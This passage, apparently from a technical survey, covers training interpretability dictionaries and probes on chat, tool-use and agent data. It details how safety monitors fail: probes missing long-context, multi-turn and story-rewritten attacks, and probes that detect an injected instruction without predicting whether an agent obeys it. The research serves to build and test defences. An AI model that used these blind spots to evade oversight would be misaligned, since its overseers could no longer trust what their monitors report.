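The user's request can also change how the model represents itself. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used SAEs to compare a model's default Assistant with characters it played. Many of the latents associated with the Assistant stayed active when the model roleplayed, but not when it wrote a story. Template and role markers alone cannot produce this difference in training data.

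### How common practice hides these positions

Published scores often exclude template tokens. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues omit padding tokens and the tokens that mark the start and end of a sequence. Omitting the start token makes sense because in many models its activation is far larger than any other. If it were 100 times as long as each of the others, it would account for about 91% of the total squared length over a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A score that included it would mostly measure how well the SAE reconstructs one token that never changes.

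These scores don't cover turn markers because McDougall and colleagues evaluate on pretraining text unless they state otherwise, and that text has no turns. They fine-tuned the SAEs for their chat models on conversations, so these SAEs may handle template tokens well, but the main scores don't measure this. Sampling can also leave out tool calls. To test whether Claude suspected it was being evaluated, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from its responses in each transcript and excluded tool calls.

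Even when an SAE is evaluated on conversations, its average error can hide poor reconstruction of template tokens. If template tokens make up 2% of the text and their squared error is five times that of other tokens, the overall average is only 8% higher than the average for the other tokens.

Explained variance can also hide the loss of important information at these positions. Suppose that the activation at the role word "assistant" always differs from the mean of all tokens by the same vector of length 10, plus an orthogonal component of +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, which are equally common. An SAE that reproduces only the constant vector has a squared error of 1, compared with a total squared distance of 101. Its explained variance is 99%, although it has lost all the information about harm. If the evaluators subtract the mean activation at that position instead,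 the explained variance is 0%.

Some teams wrap web documents in a chat template, as if each were a user's message. This takes little effort and requires no conversations, but the template tokens then appear outside the situations in which they usually occur. The Pile SAE in the refusal experiment was trained on such documents. Among the latents that differed most between harmful and harmless instructions, one fired on control tokens but often after the model's replies, and another fired on newlines, often in text about chemistry. Only the third, which fired on control tokens after harmless instructions, was easy to relate to the task. Its behavior fits the training data, since wrapped web pages are usually harmless.

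The same researchers trained another SAE on only the user instructions from the chat collection, without the replies. It used about 100 million tokens and reproduced the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE, which was trained on four times as much text. The results from Ye and colleagues suggest one reason. If writing style matters more than tags, putting an encyclopedia article in user tags probably reproduces only part of a real request's effect on the activations.

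Wrapped web text is better than the Qwen results suggest. Google's published SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B were also trained on it, and Joad and colleagues used them to find latents that, at the position before the reply, increased refusals when added to the model. However, they needed about ten latents per category, and smaller sets gave unstable results, so these SAEs also seem to have learned only pieces of the concept.

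### Keeping, masking or reweighting template tokens

A team that trains a dictionary on conversations can keep template tokens at their natural frequency, mask them, or give them more weight. Keeping them at their natural frequency is simplest, and the constant component of the activations at each marker needs few latents because a chat format has only a few kinds of marker. The main waste is computation on tokens before the user's first message, which have the same activations in every conversation with the same system prompt. The team can avoid this by keeping only a few copies of those activations.

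Template tokens at their natural frequency may still provide too few examples of the situations that matter. Suppose that 2% of tokens are template tokens and one request in 1,000 is harmful. A component that appears only on the template tokens of harmful requests then occurs once in 50,000 tokens. That is below the estimated cutoff of one in 33,000 for a dictionary of 32,768 latents, so it would probably not get its own latent. If the team counts each template token ten times, template tokens make up about 17% of the training weight, and the component's effective frequency rises to about one in 5,900.

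Counting template tokens ten times reduces the remaining text's share of the weight from 98% to 83%. A concept that occurs only in that text must be about 18% more common than before to get a latent. Reweighting also cannot add situations that are missing from the data. If the training data contains no harmful requests, the extra weight only improves the reconstruction of template tokens that follow harmless ones. A team could add harmful requests instead, which would help at other token positions too, but it would have to find or write them.

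Masking is reasonable for padding and the start token. Also masking the template tokens after a request frees some latents for other uses, but makes the SAE's output at those positions unreliable. Anyone who substitutes the SAE's reconstructions into the model would have to leave these activations unchanged, and auditors would lose a position where refusal is relatively easy to read. They could use a separate probe there, but only for properties they already know to look for.

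However a team trains its tools, it should score template positions separately and subtract each position's mean. This takes little computation. Collecting 10,000 examples of the assistant header takes 10,000 turns, or 2.5 million tokens at 250 tokens per turn, which is under 1% of the text used to train each SAE in the refusal experiment. Finding enough rare cases is harder. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the sample would contain only about ten harmful requests, so evaluators need a balanced test set as well as ordinary traffic. Joad and colleagues used at least 32 prompts that called for refusal in each category, with an equal number of harmless ones.

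The scores apply only to the template the team tested. A new role word or a different tool-call format can change the activations of every token after it, and the model's behavior, even if the weights stay the same. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat with one template and tested it with others, and recommends fine-tuning without the safety prompt but adding it when the model is in use.

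To check a new template, a team can run the same conversations through the model in the old and new formats and compare the scores at corresponding positions. This needs no new user data or training. But if the new format adds or reorders markers, some positions will have no counterpart, and the team will have to locate again where the model collects the information. It may also need to reset the thresholds of any probes that read those positions. If the dictionary's scores have fallen, the dictionary will need more training on conversations in the new format.

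## Mixing chat and tool-use data into dictionary training

A team that wants a dictionary to cover conversations has to decide how many to add to the training text, and when. It can mix them with web text from the start, train on web text first and conversations afterwards, or train on conversations alone. It can also add text on a single topic. Each choice gives more latents to some concepts and fewer to others, and simple arithmetic predicts much of the effect.

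### The mixing share

Let α be the fraction of training tokens that come from conversations, with the rest from web text. A concept's frequency in the mixture is

```
p(α) = (1 − α) · p_web + α · p_chat
```

The concept in the earlier example occurred once in 10 million web tokens and once in 10,000 chat tokens. If a tenth of the training tokens come from conversations, then

```
p(0.1) = 0.9 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1/99,000
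```

When conversations make up 10% of the training data, the concept is about 100 times as common. It appears about 4,000 times in 400 million training tokens instead of 40, and all but 36 of those occurrences are in conversations.

By the rough rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept has an even chance of getting a latent if it occurs about once per N tokens, where N is the number of live latents. Setting p(α) equal to 1/N gives the smallest share that should be enough:

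```
α_min = (1/N − p_web) / (p_chat − p_web)
```

| Live latents | Smallest chat share for the example concept |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 61% |
| 32,768 | 30% |
| 131,072 | 7.5% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.9% |

A 10% share is therefore too small for a dictionary as narrow as those in the refusal experiment, but large enough for a dictionary four times as wide.

Concepts that occur only in web text become rarer in the mixture. To stay above the cutoff, such a concept must be 11% more common in web text than before at α = 0.1, and 43% more common at α = 0.3. In the worst case, web pages and conversations share no concepts. If both also follow Zipf's law in the same way, the latents divide between them in the same proportion as the tokens, so a dictionary of 32,768 latents loses about 3,300 of its web latents at α = 0.1. The real loss should be much smaller, because the two kinds of text share most of their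 grammar and many of their topics. Widening the dictionary by a factor of 1/(1 − α) would make up for even the worst-case loss.

The formula extends to any number of sources, so a team can give tool-use data its own share. But each share must be the source's actual fraction of the training tokens. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) describes a language model whose pretraining mixture gave chat-formatted examples a weight of 10%. The pool was tiny and ran out, so the sampler drew from larger sources instead, and the examples made up only about 0.1% of roughly 10 billion tokens. The same shortfall in SAE training would raise the example concept's frequency only to one in 5 million.

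### One mixed corpus from the start

The simplest recipe is to draw from both sources throughout training. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), a project from Anthropic's fellows program, used about 70% text from The Pile, 30% conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 0.5% examples of insecure code and bad medical advice. The SAEs had 131,072 latents and trained on 500 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

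The researchers then fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice, which made them misbehave more broadly, as GPT-4o had in the study by Wang and colleagues. They measured how fine-tuning changed the average activation at the last template token before the reply, and ranked latents by how closely their directions matched that change. The top 200 for Llama included latents for psychological manipulation, scams, and jailbreaks that ask for an evil persona. Disabling ten relevant latents in one layer of each model made misaligned answers much less common but did not eliminate them. The researchers were surprised that many of the latents also became stronger in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice.

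To test the mixture itself, they trained three more SAEs on different data for one layer of Llama. SAEs trained on pretraining text seemed to yield substantially fewer latents related to misalignment than those trained on conversations. This initial analysis used activations from a template position, where training on conversations probably helps most. The direction of the result is consistent with the arithmetic. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, the example concept would be about 76 times too rare to meet the cutoff on web text alone, but about four times as common as the cutoff requires with a 30% chat share. Wang and colleagues succeeded without conversations, but their dictionary had 16 times as many latents and was trained on over 200 times as many tokens.

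### Web text first, conversations afterwards

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind started with the finished SAE for each pretrained Gemma 3 model and continued training it on activations from the corresponding chat model. To produce those activations, they took user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant, another public collection of conversations, and had the chat model write its own replies. The original replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M came from 25 different models, and Gemma's activations on those replies may differ from its activations on its own replies.

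Starting from an existing SAE makes training converge faster and keeps sparsity stable. It also lets researchers compare each latent with its predecessor. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) uses a similar procedure to find how fine-tuning changes a transformer.

The second stage contains no web text, but the SAE keeps some of its web latents. In most designs, a latent changes mainly on tokens where it fires, so one for something that never comes up in conversations stays nearly the same. Latents that fire on both kinds of text shift toward their use in conversations, which can make them less accurate on web pages. To represent new concepts, the SAE has to use latents that rarely fire or repurpose others. McDougall and colleagues cite earlier results suggesting that the move from a pretrained to a chat model usually requires replacing few latents.

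In *To Call or Not to Call*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) applied the two stages to tool use. They wanted to know why agents call tools when they shouldn't, for instance by sending a command to a music service before the user has named a song. They trained an SAE for each of six open models, first on about 50 million tokens of OpenWebText2, a web corpus, and then on about 10 million tokens from When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether models know when to call a tool. They began with broad text because an SAE that starts on narrow data may have gaps in its coverage.

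Five or fewer latents were typically almost as good as a probe on the full activation at predicting whether a model would call a tool or ask for more information. The same number of random latents did little better than chance. When the latents for calling and for not calling were equally active, all six models were still more likely to call a tool. Correcting for this bias in five of the models raised accuracy by 4 to 17 percentage points on requests that needed no call.

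In the prediction test, Shi and colleagues compared their latents with random ones and with the full activation, but not with latents from an SAE that had skipped the second stage. It is therefore unclear how much the tool-use data contributed. The test examples also came from When2Call, though from a different split, and each involves a single decision rather than a full agent run.

Tool-use data made up a sixth of the 60 million tokens. If it had been mixed in from the start, each concept would have appeared just as many times, but the final weights depend more on the data used last. A team worried about performance on web text could keep some web text in the second stage.

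### Training on the target domain alone

Training a dictionary without web text leaves every latent for the target domain. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this on seven Llama and Qwen chat models, using about 41 million training tokens per SAE. They also examined packing, the common practice of joining documents end to end and cutting the result into equal-length blocks. The model can then attend to an unrelated conversation earlier in the block, which changes its activations. In deployment, unrelated conversations aren't normally joined this way.

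The team trained SAEs on packed text from The Pile, on packed conversations, and on conversations that the model processed one at a time. They call the last method finetuning-aligned sequential training (FAST). The table gives squared errors for one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as percentages of the Pile SAE's error. "Special tokens" are turn markers and similar control tokens.

| Training text | Error, all tokens | Error, special tokens |
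|---|---|---|
| The Pile, packed | 100% | 100% |
| Conversations, packed | 69% | 8% |
| Conversations, one at a time (FAST) | 65% | 4% |

Most of the improvement came from the choice of text, especially on special tokens. Packing mattered more for how interpretable the latents were. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GPT-4o found a clear pattern in 7.0% of the latents from packed Pile text, 10.2% from packed conversations and 21.1% from FAST. Limiting FAST to the same 2,048-token contexts as the packed SAEs barely changed its results, so longer contexts do not explain its advantage. In an early layer of the same model, however, one FAST SAE's error over all tokens was about 25 times that of the Pile SAE.

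Li and colleagues computed their reconstruction scores on 5,000 held-out dialogues, so the scores do not measure how much performance the chat SAEs lost on web pages. That loss was large in the refusal experiment.

Some chat-only dictionaries are also trained on very little text. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trains SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200,000 tokens from the UltraChat dataset. A concept that occurs once in 10,000 tokens would appear there about 20 times.

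A 2024 experiment on Gemma 2B compared three ways of using a small domain dataset, 1 to 10 million tokens of textbooks on one subject. The researcher continued training a general web SAE on the textbooks, trained a small SAE on them from scratch, and trained another small SAE to reconstruct only what the general SAE had missed. The first two methods restored the model's predictions slightly better than the third. But continued training hardly changed the encoder, and the latents kept their old interpretations, so better reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has gained new concepts.

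The SAE trained on the part the general dictionary missed found latents that were rarer on web text and less similar to existing ones. In a blind comparison, two raters also judged its latents more specific to the subject than those of the SAE trained from scratch. This approach is attractive for auditors because it leaves the general dictionary unchanged, but the experiment covered only one model and no conversations.

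Narrow data can also cause feature splitting, in which a latent for a broad concept is replaced by several latents for narrower ones. Researchers usually see this when they widen a dictionary, and narrowing the data should have a similar effect because fewer concepts share the same number of latents. By the worst-case estimate above, raising the share of conversations from 10% to 100% gives chat concepts ten times as many latents. A latent for requests for help with illegal activity might then split into latents for drugs, weapons and fraud, and an auditor who monitored only one of them would miss the other requests.

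### Oversampling one topic

Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, with 34 million latents, had few latents specific to biological weapons. The most relevant latents responded to broader material on making dangerous or illegal things, such as bombs and drugs. The team then added synthetic text about bioweapons to the training mixture (*Circuits Updates*, 2024). Afterwards, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts responded to text about modifying pathogens, and another important latent to text about dispersing viral particles.

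The mixing formula suggests that this can take little data. Suppose a concept occurs once in 1,000 tokens of text on the topic and never elsewhere. If that text makes up 0.1% of the mixture, the concept occurs once in a million tokens, which gives it an even chance of having a latent in a dictionary with a million live latents. All other concepts become only 0.1% rarer. For a billion training tokens, the team would need a million on the topic.

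Adding a larger share of specialized data makes concepts found only in the rest of the training data much rarer. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, mention a dictionary trained on a "90% bio mix". If this means that 90% of the tokens were about biology, concepts found only in other text became ten times rarer.

The same team used latents to classify prompts about bioweapons as harmful or harmless. Oversampling biology text improved the classifier on every test set except the human-written one, which is probably the closest to real traffic. The classifiers also trained on synthetic prompts, in which requests for academic formatting were mostly harmless. When the researchers added such a request to 300 harmful prompts, classifiers using latents and those using the original activations both rated almost all of the prompts harmless.

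Oversampling does not always produce a better latent; Smith and colleagues found no improvement for harmful intent. Modifying a pathogen is a more specific concept, which could explain why the results differed.

### Choosing the share

A team can choose α by listing the concepts that an audit needs, estimating how often each occurs in conversations, and calculating the smallest α that gives each one a reasonable chance of getting a latent. If the result is much above 30%, widening the dictionary is probably better than raising α, because it doesn't reduce coverage of web concepts. Matching α to the share of conversations in the product's own traffic is a poor fit for a chatbot, because that share is close to 100% and the dictionary still needs web data to cover the articles and documents that users paste in.

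The estimate needs testing because the cutoff rule is rough and the damage to general text is hard to predict. The experiments on mixed and chat-only training used about 30% or 100% conversations, so the damage from a 10% share still needs to be measured. A team could train SAEs at two or three shares, with several seeds each, and score them separately on web text, conversations and tool use.

Loss recovered is a poor guide to how much data to use. For an SAE with about 65,000 latents on Qwen3-8B, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports 98.4% loss recovered after 5 million training tokens and 98.9% after 500 million. With a 10% chat share, the example concept would appear about 50 times in the shorter run and 5,000 times in the longer one. In the same comparison, feature absorption worsened from 2.6% to 12% with more training. Absorption occurs when a general latent fails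 to activate on cases where a narrower latent activates instead.

Recent public releases offer little guidance on how much chat data to include. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for seven Qwen models, only one of which is a chat model. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides SAEs for Qwen3 chat models, on the grounds that these better represent deployment. However, it trains the SAEs on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. It also compares five SAE suites, listing a public text corpus as the training data for two and describing the data for the other three as proprietary. It does not give a chat share for any of the five.

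### Public chat logs as training material

Teams without their own traffic depend on a few public collections. Li and colleagues combined five, totaling 11.4 million samples. WildChat contains a million conversations with ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contains another million with various models. The other three are instruction datasets, one of them fully synthetic, so much of this "chat data" does not record real use.

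Removing duplicates reduced the collection to 4.8 million samples, but it also changed the frequencies in the mixing formula. The procedure discards a conversation if it shares any run of 20 words with an earlier one. People often copy popular jailbreaks word for word, so a long jailbreak that appears in 1,000 conversations might remain in only one. This makes the training data more varied, but the jailbreak may then be too rare for the dictionary to learn a latent for it. Teams could exempt such prompts from deduplication or add them back in a chosen proportion.

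The papers introducing LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat date from 2023 and 2024, so the logs predate current models and most current uses of agents. Both datasets come from free public services, whose users probably test the limits of chatbots more often than paying customers do and share confidential work less often. A rate estimated from these logs may be far from the rate in a particular product.

Regenerating the replies, as McDougall and colleagues did, updates the model's side of the conversation but not the user's. It also works best for a user's opening message, because a later message such as "that didn't work" refers to the original reply, which regeneration has replaced.

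### Costs and the remaining gap

Mixing stored conversations into the data adds little computation if the number of training tokens stays fixed. The runs Li and colleagues timed on eight A100 GPUs took 16 to 18 hours with packing and about 14 without. Generating new replies takes longer than reading stored ones because the model has to write them one token at a time.

The storage needed depends on whether the team keeps the activations. At 4,096 numbers of four bytes each, the activations from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B take up about 670 GB for 41 million tokens. Li and colleagues instead used a buffer of 262,144 activations, or about 4.3 GB. They shuffled it, trained on half, and refilled that half with new activations. In a mixed run, each refill should contain activations from both kinds of text so that the dictionary doesn't train on one kind at a time.

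Training a large dictionary can also require more conversations than are publicly available. OpenAI trained its 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens, and making 10% of that chat would take 4 billion tokens. Li and colleagues' 4.8 million samples would provide about 2.4 billion, assuming 500 tokens each, so a team would have to repeat them or generate more.

Increasing the share of added data doesn't help with a concept that the added data lacks. If p_chat is zero, a larger α only makes the concept rarer. Public logs are unlikely to contain a particular product's system prompt, tools or internal documents. They are also short. About 97% of Li and colleagues' samples had at most 2,048 tokens, and the persona project used contexts of at most 1,024, so neither provides activations from late in a long agent run.

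Preprocessing can remove some of the activations that chat and tool-use data add. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen-Scope filters out activations with large norms but does not specify the exact threshold. Users therefore cannot tell whether the filter removes any template tokens.

A team can estimate the remaining gap by comparing the SAE's error on held-out conversations from its training mixture with its error on a sample of the product's traffic. Even a small sample will reveal a large difference in average error, but rare concepts still need targeted tests.

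## Long contexts and agent trajectories

Public chat logs are too short to represent agent runs, which can last for hours. The full record of a run, called an agent trajectory, is often mostly tool output. Including trajectories in an interpretability tool's data takes more compute than including any other part of deployment. To produce an activation near the end of a run, the model must first process everything before it, so a team needs enough compute to process the whole run even if it keeps only a few activations.

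### Accuracy later in a sequence

*Llama Scope* trained its SAEs on sequences of 1,024 tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used only 256 in its main experiments to save compute, after finding that lengths from 32 to 512 made little difference to the property it studied.

Length alone seems to degrade a dictionary only modestly, at least up to a point. *Llama Scope* tested its SAEs on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens each. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the SAEs used 55 latents per token instead of 50. The error had nearly stopped rising by then. *Gemma Scope* (2024), an earlier suite for Gemma 2, found a similar curve for SAEs on the residual stream. The error was nearly flat after 100 tokens for SAEs on attention sublayers, while for those on MLP sublayers it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly.

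But 8,192 tokens is about a seventh of a 60,000-token run. The *Llama Scope* test also varied only the length of the text. Late tokens in an agent run differ from web text in content as well, since they follow dozens of tool outputs and the model's own earlier decisions.

### Counting the tokens in a run

In an illustrative run of 60,000 tokens, 5% are action tokens, meaning the text of the model's own tool calls. A team that trains on every token trains on 3,000 action tokens and 57,000 others. If the run contains 40 tool calls, only 40 tokens come immediately before a call, or one in 1,500.

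A team that can keep only a tenth of the activations might choose 6,000 at random. About 300 of these would be action tokens, and about four would come just before a call. The team could instead keep all 3,000 action tokens and 3,000 of the others, which would raise the share of action tokens from 5% to 50%.

Like extra weight on template tokens, sampling by role changes which concepts get a latent. For a dictionary of 32,768 latents, the cutoff is one in 33,000 tokens. A concept that occurs only in action tokens, once in every 5,000 of them, has a frequency of one in 100,000 under random sampling and one in 10,000 under sampling by role, so it would probably get a latent only in the second case. A concept that occurs once in 20,000 of the remaining tokens would probably lose its latent, because its frequency falls from one in 21,000 to one in 40,000. A team that wants to detect malicious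 instructions inside tool outputs should therefore be careful about favoring action tokens.

Long runs also make the data less varied. A budget of 400 million tokens covers about 390,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens but fewer than 6,700 complete runs of 60,000. Keeping activations from a tenth of each run's tokens would spread the same number of activations over about 67,000 runs, but the model would have to process 4 billion tokens to produce them. Each token also takes more compute to process in a 60,000-token run, because it attends to 30,000 earlier tokens on average, compared with about 500 in a 1,024-token sequence.

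Storage is the other large expense. An activation from Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, which take up 14,336 bytes at four bytes each:

```
one run of 60,000 tokens, one layer       0.86 GB
400 million tokens, one layer             5.7 TB
400 million tokens, all 28 layers         161 TB
```

Storing each number in two bytes halves these figures. A small buffer like the one Li and colleagues used avoids the storage, but the team then has to rerun the model for every new experiment.

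### Probes on prompts of a million tokens

Context length can matter far more for probes than for dictionaries, as Kramár and colleagues found with their cyberattack probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is difficult because harmful requests resemble legitimate security work and, to a lesser extent, ordinary programming. The training set contained 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks, in which an innocent-looking conversation gradually becomes malicious. The probes read activations from a layer halfway through the model.

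For the long-context tests, the team surrounded short requests with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. The table gives error rates for some of the classifiers, including Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when prompted to judge each request. "Rewritten" attacks are harmful requests that another Gemini model turned into stories.

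| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
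| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 44.8% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-means attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 27.6% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The linear probe gives every token the same weight, so hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code outweigh a short request. An attention probe learns to give relevant tokens more weight, but its weights must still add up to one. If a harmful request has 100 tokens, each with 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request gets 99% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 10% in a prompt of 900,000.

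The new architectures avoid averaging over the whole prompt. A MultiMax probe has several heads that each score every token, and the probe adds up each head's highest score. The rolling-means probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at similar solutions on its own. The search trained its candidate probes only on short prompts but used some long ones to evaluate them.

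Taking a maximum creates the opposite problem, since false alarms become more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of setting off an alarm, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would set it off 0.1% of the time and a prompt of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. The MultiMax probe in the table flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts, and a version with twice as many heads flagged 82%. Averaging over short windows makes a single stray token less likely to trigger the probe.

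Training on long prompts also worked, reducing the attention probe's misses on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, but it made training 22 times as expensive. At Qwen2.5-7B's width, one layer's activations for a single 900,000-token prompt would take about 13 GB. Kramár and colleagues could not fit the full set into their accelerators' memory and had to build a system to load it in pieces.

None of the new designs did as well on the other shifts. The three in the table missed 26% to 32% of multi-turn attacks and 28% to 45% of rewritten ones. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization requires both a suitable architecture and diverse training data. Their results support the need for a suitable architecture well, but they support the need for diverse data less directly, because the main comparison includes no probe trained without multi-turn conversations, and 41 examples may be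 too few.

The weighted error can also mislead. It counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, which makes sense when attacks are rare. But the attention probe missed seven in eight long attacks and still had a weighted error of 3.53%, better than the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The team also writes that one version of the rolling-means probe outperformed all the language models, but its weighted error was 2.50%, worse than that of both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

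Probes are more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than the language models, which makes it practical to combine the two. A cascade uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and sends the other prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide. At another setting, the cascade beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. But the cascade doesn't send Flash the prompts that the probe confidently scores as harmless, so a cascade built on the linear probe would still miss most long attacks.

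These findings informed the probes that Google now uses on live Gemini traffic. The findings are less informative about agents, because the probes read only prompts, and a long prompt with one inserted request doesn't include the model's own earlier actions.

### Probes that read an agent before it acts

An agent can do damage as soon as it calls a tool, so a useful monitor has to flag the danger before the call. Several 2026 studies trained probes on the activations just before an action, with conflicting results.

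Much of the work concerns prompt injection, an attack that Ye and colleagues simulated by hiding instructions in web pages. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) tested whether probes can distinguish an agent having read such an instruction from its being about to obey it. The data came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with injected instructions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct called a tool the attacker wanted in 141 cases and ignored the injection in 99. Another 40 cases contained no attack.

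Sinha first trained a probe to separate the 141 unsafe cases from the rest. It flagged every unsafe case before the action, but also all 99 cases in which the agent ignored the injection and 18 of the 40 clean ones. Sinha then retrained on attacked cases alone, so that the probe could not use the presence of an attack to separate them. The table gives AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the probe tends to score negative cases higher.

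| Model | Obvious training: detects an attack | Obvious training: predicts the action | Attacked cases only: predicts the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 |

The last column uses a somewhat stronger type of probe. With the original type, Qwen's score rose only to 0.763, so the change in data accounts for roughly half of the improvement.

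Mistral probably differs because 313 of its 353 safe cases contained an attack, so detecting attacks did little to separate safe from unsafe. In real traffic, nearly all safe runs would contain no attack, so a probe trained on a representative sample could do very well by detecting attacks alone. A training set for this kind of probe should therefore include many failed attacks, even though this departs from the deployment distribution.

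Sinha offers this as a possible explanation for a negative result by Fomin, David and LeVi, who state in their paper's title that such probes "read the situation, not the action". According to Sinha, they found a direction that perfectly separated the two kinds of example used to construct it but did not fire in any of 342 test cases in which the model went on to act unsafely. Sinha reproduced the general pattern but did not reanalyze their data.

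*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a related failure in agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its probe separated visible injections from clean runs with an AUROC of 0.998, but its AUROC for separating injections from scrambled controls was 0.489, no better than chance. Probes may also respond to other things that change before an action, such as whether the task needs a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that a linear probe can detect this need with no attacker involved, so a probe that appears to detect attacks might partly be detecting the need for a tool.

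It is also unclear how much activations add beyond the text. In Sinha's main comparison, a simple classifier based on word frequencies in the visible context scored 0.855, practically the same as the probe. When Sinha kept each user task entirely in either the training or the test data, the probe scored 0.795 and the text classifier 0.780, while a weaker text classifier scored only 0.673. Comparing the probe with only the weaker classifier would have suggested that activations had a large advantage. *Doomed from the Start* (2026), which predicts whether an agent's run will fail, did find activations consistently more predictive than the agent's observable behavior, though the size of that advantage presumably depends on the strength of its behavioral baseline.

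Long runs are also harder to monitor, because a monitor that checks every step has many chances to be wrong. If it has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 40 tool calls, and the errors are independent, it will interrupt about a third of harmless runs. *Doomed from the Start* therefore sets its thresholds by the share of successful runs that pass every check. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) argues that a monitor also needs the context of each decision, and combines activations with the model's uncertainty and information about the situation.

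### Existing dictionaries on agent runs

These studies train new probes on agent data but less often train new dictionaries, apart from those given a second stage of training on short tool-use examples. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) trained probes on the latents of public SAEs for GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, using multi-step records from an NVIDIA function-calling dataset. One probe predicted whether the next step required a tool, with 75.3% accuracy for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. Always guessing the more common answer would be right about half the time.

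A second probe classified the next tool call as low, medium or high risk. For GPT-OSS, its accuracy was 90.3%, only slightly better than the 88.8% from always answering "low". But it identified 49 of the 69 high-risk calls, which an auditor would care about more than overall accuracy. The first probe was correct more often on a second benchmark than on the original data, so that benchmark was probably easier and the result is weak evidence of robustness.

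In the held-out test, probes on the original activations were more accurate than probes on the SAE latents. This may be partly because Tatsat and Shater averaged the last 32 activations before passing them to the SAEs, which were trained to reconstruct the activations of individual tokens.

### Averaging over a turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, measured how much this matters. They trained one SAE on individual activations from the assistant's turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and another on the average activation over each turn. Both had 32,768 latents and used the same layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives squared error divided by the squared length of the input, so an SAE that always output zeros would score 1.

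| SAE trained on | Error on turn averages | Error on individual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn averages | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Individual tokens | 0.355 | 0.162 |

The ordinary SAE's error more than doubled on averages, and the turn-averaged SAE was worse than useless on individual tokens. Der and colleagues also trained a nested SAE, in which half of the latents must reconstruct the average and all of them must reconstruct each token. Its errors were 0.116 and 0.167, close to the lower of the other two SAEs' errors in each column.

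The main attraction of a turn-averaged SAE is its small output. Anthropic's interpretability team, which worked with the researchers, notes that an ordinary SAE can produce thousands to millions of latent activations even for a short transcript, many of them about syntax or particular words. A turn-averaged SAE produces 128 per turn, however long the turn is. Averaging also reduced the training set from 266 million tokens to 1.58 million averages, which at four bytes per number cuts storage from 3.8 TB to 23 GB. The model still has to process every token to compute the averages.

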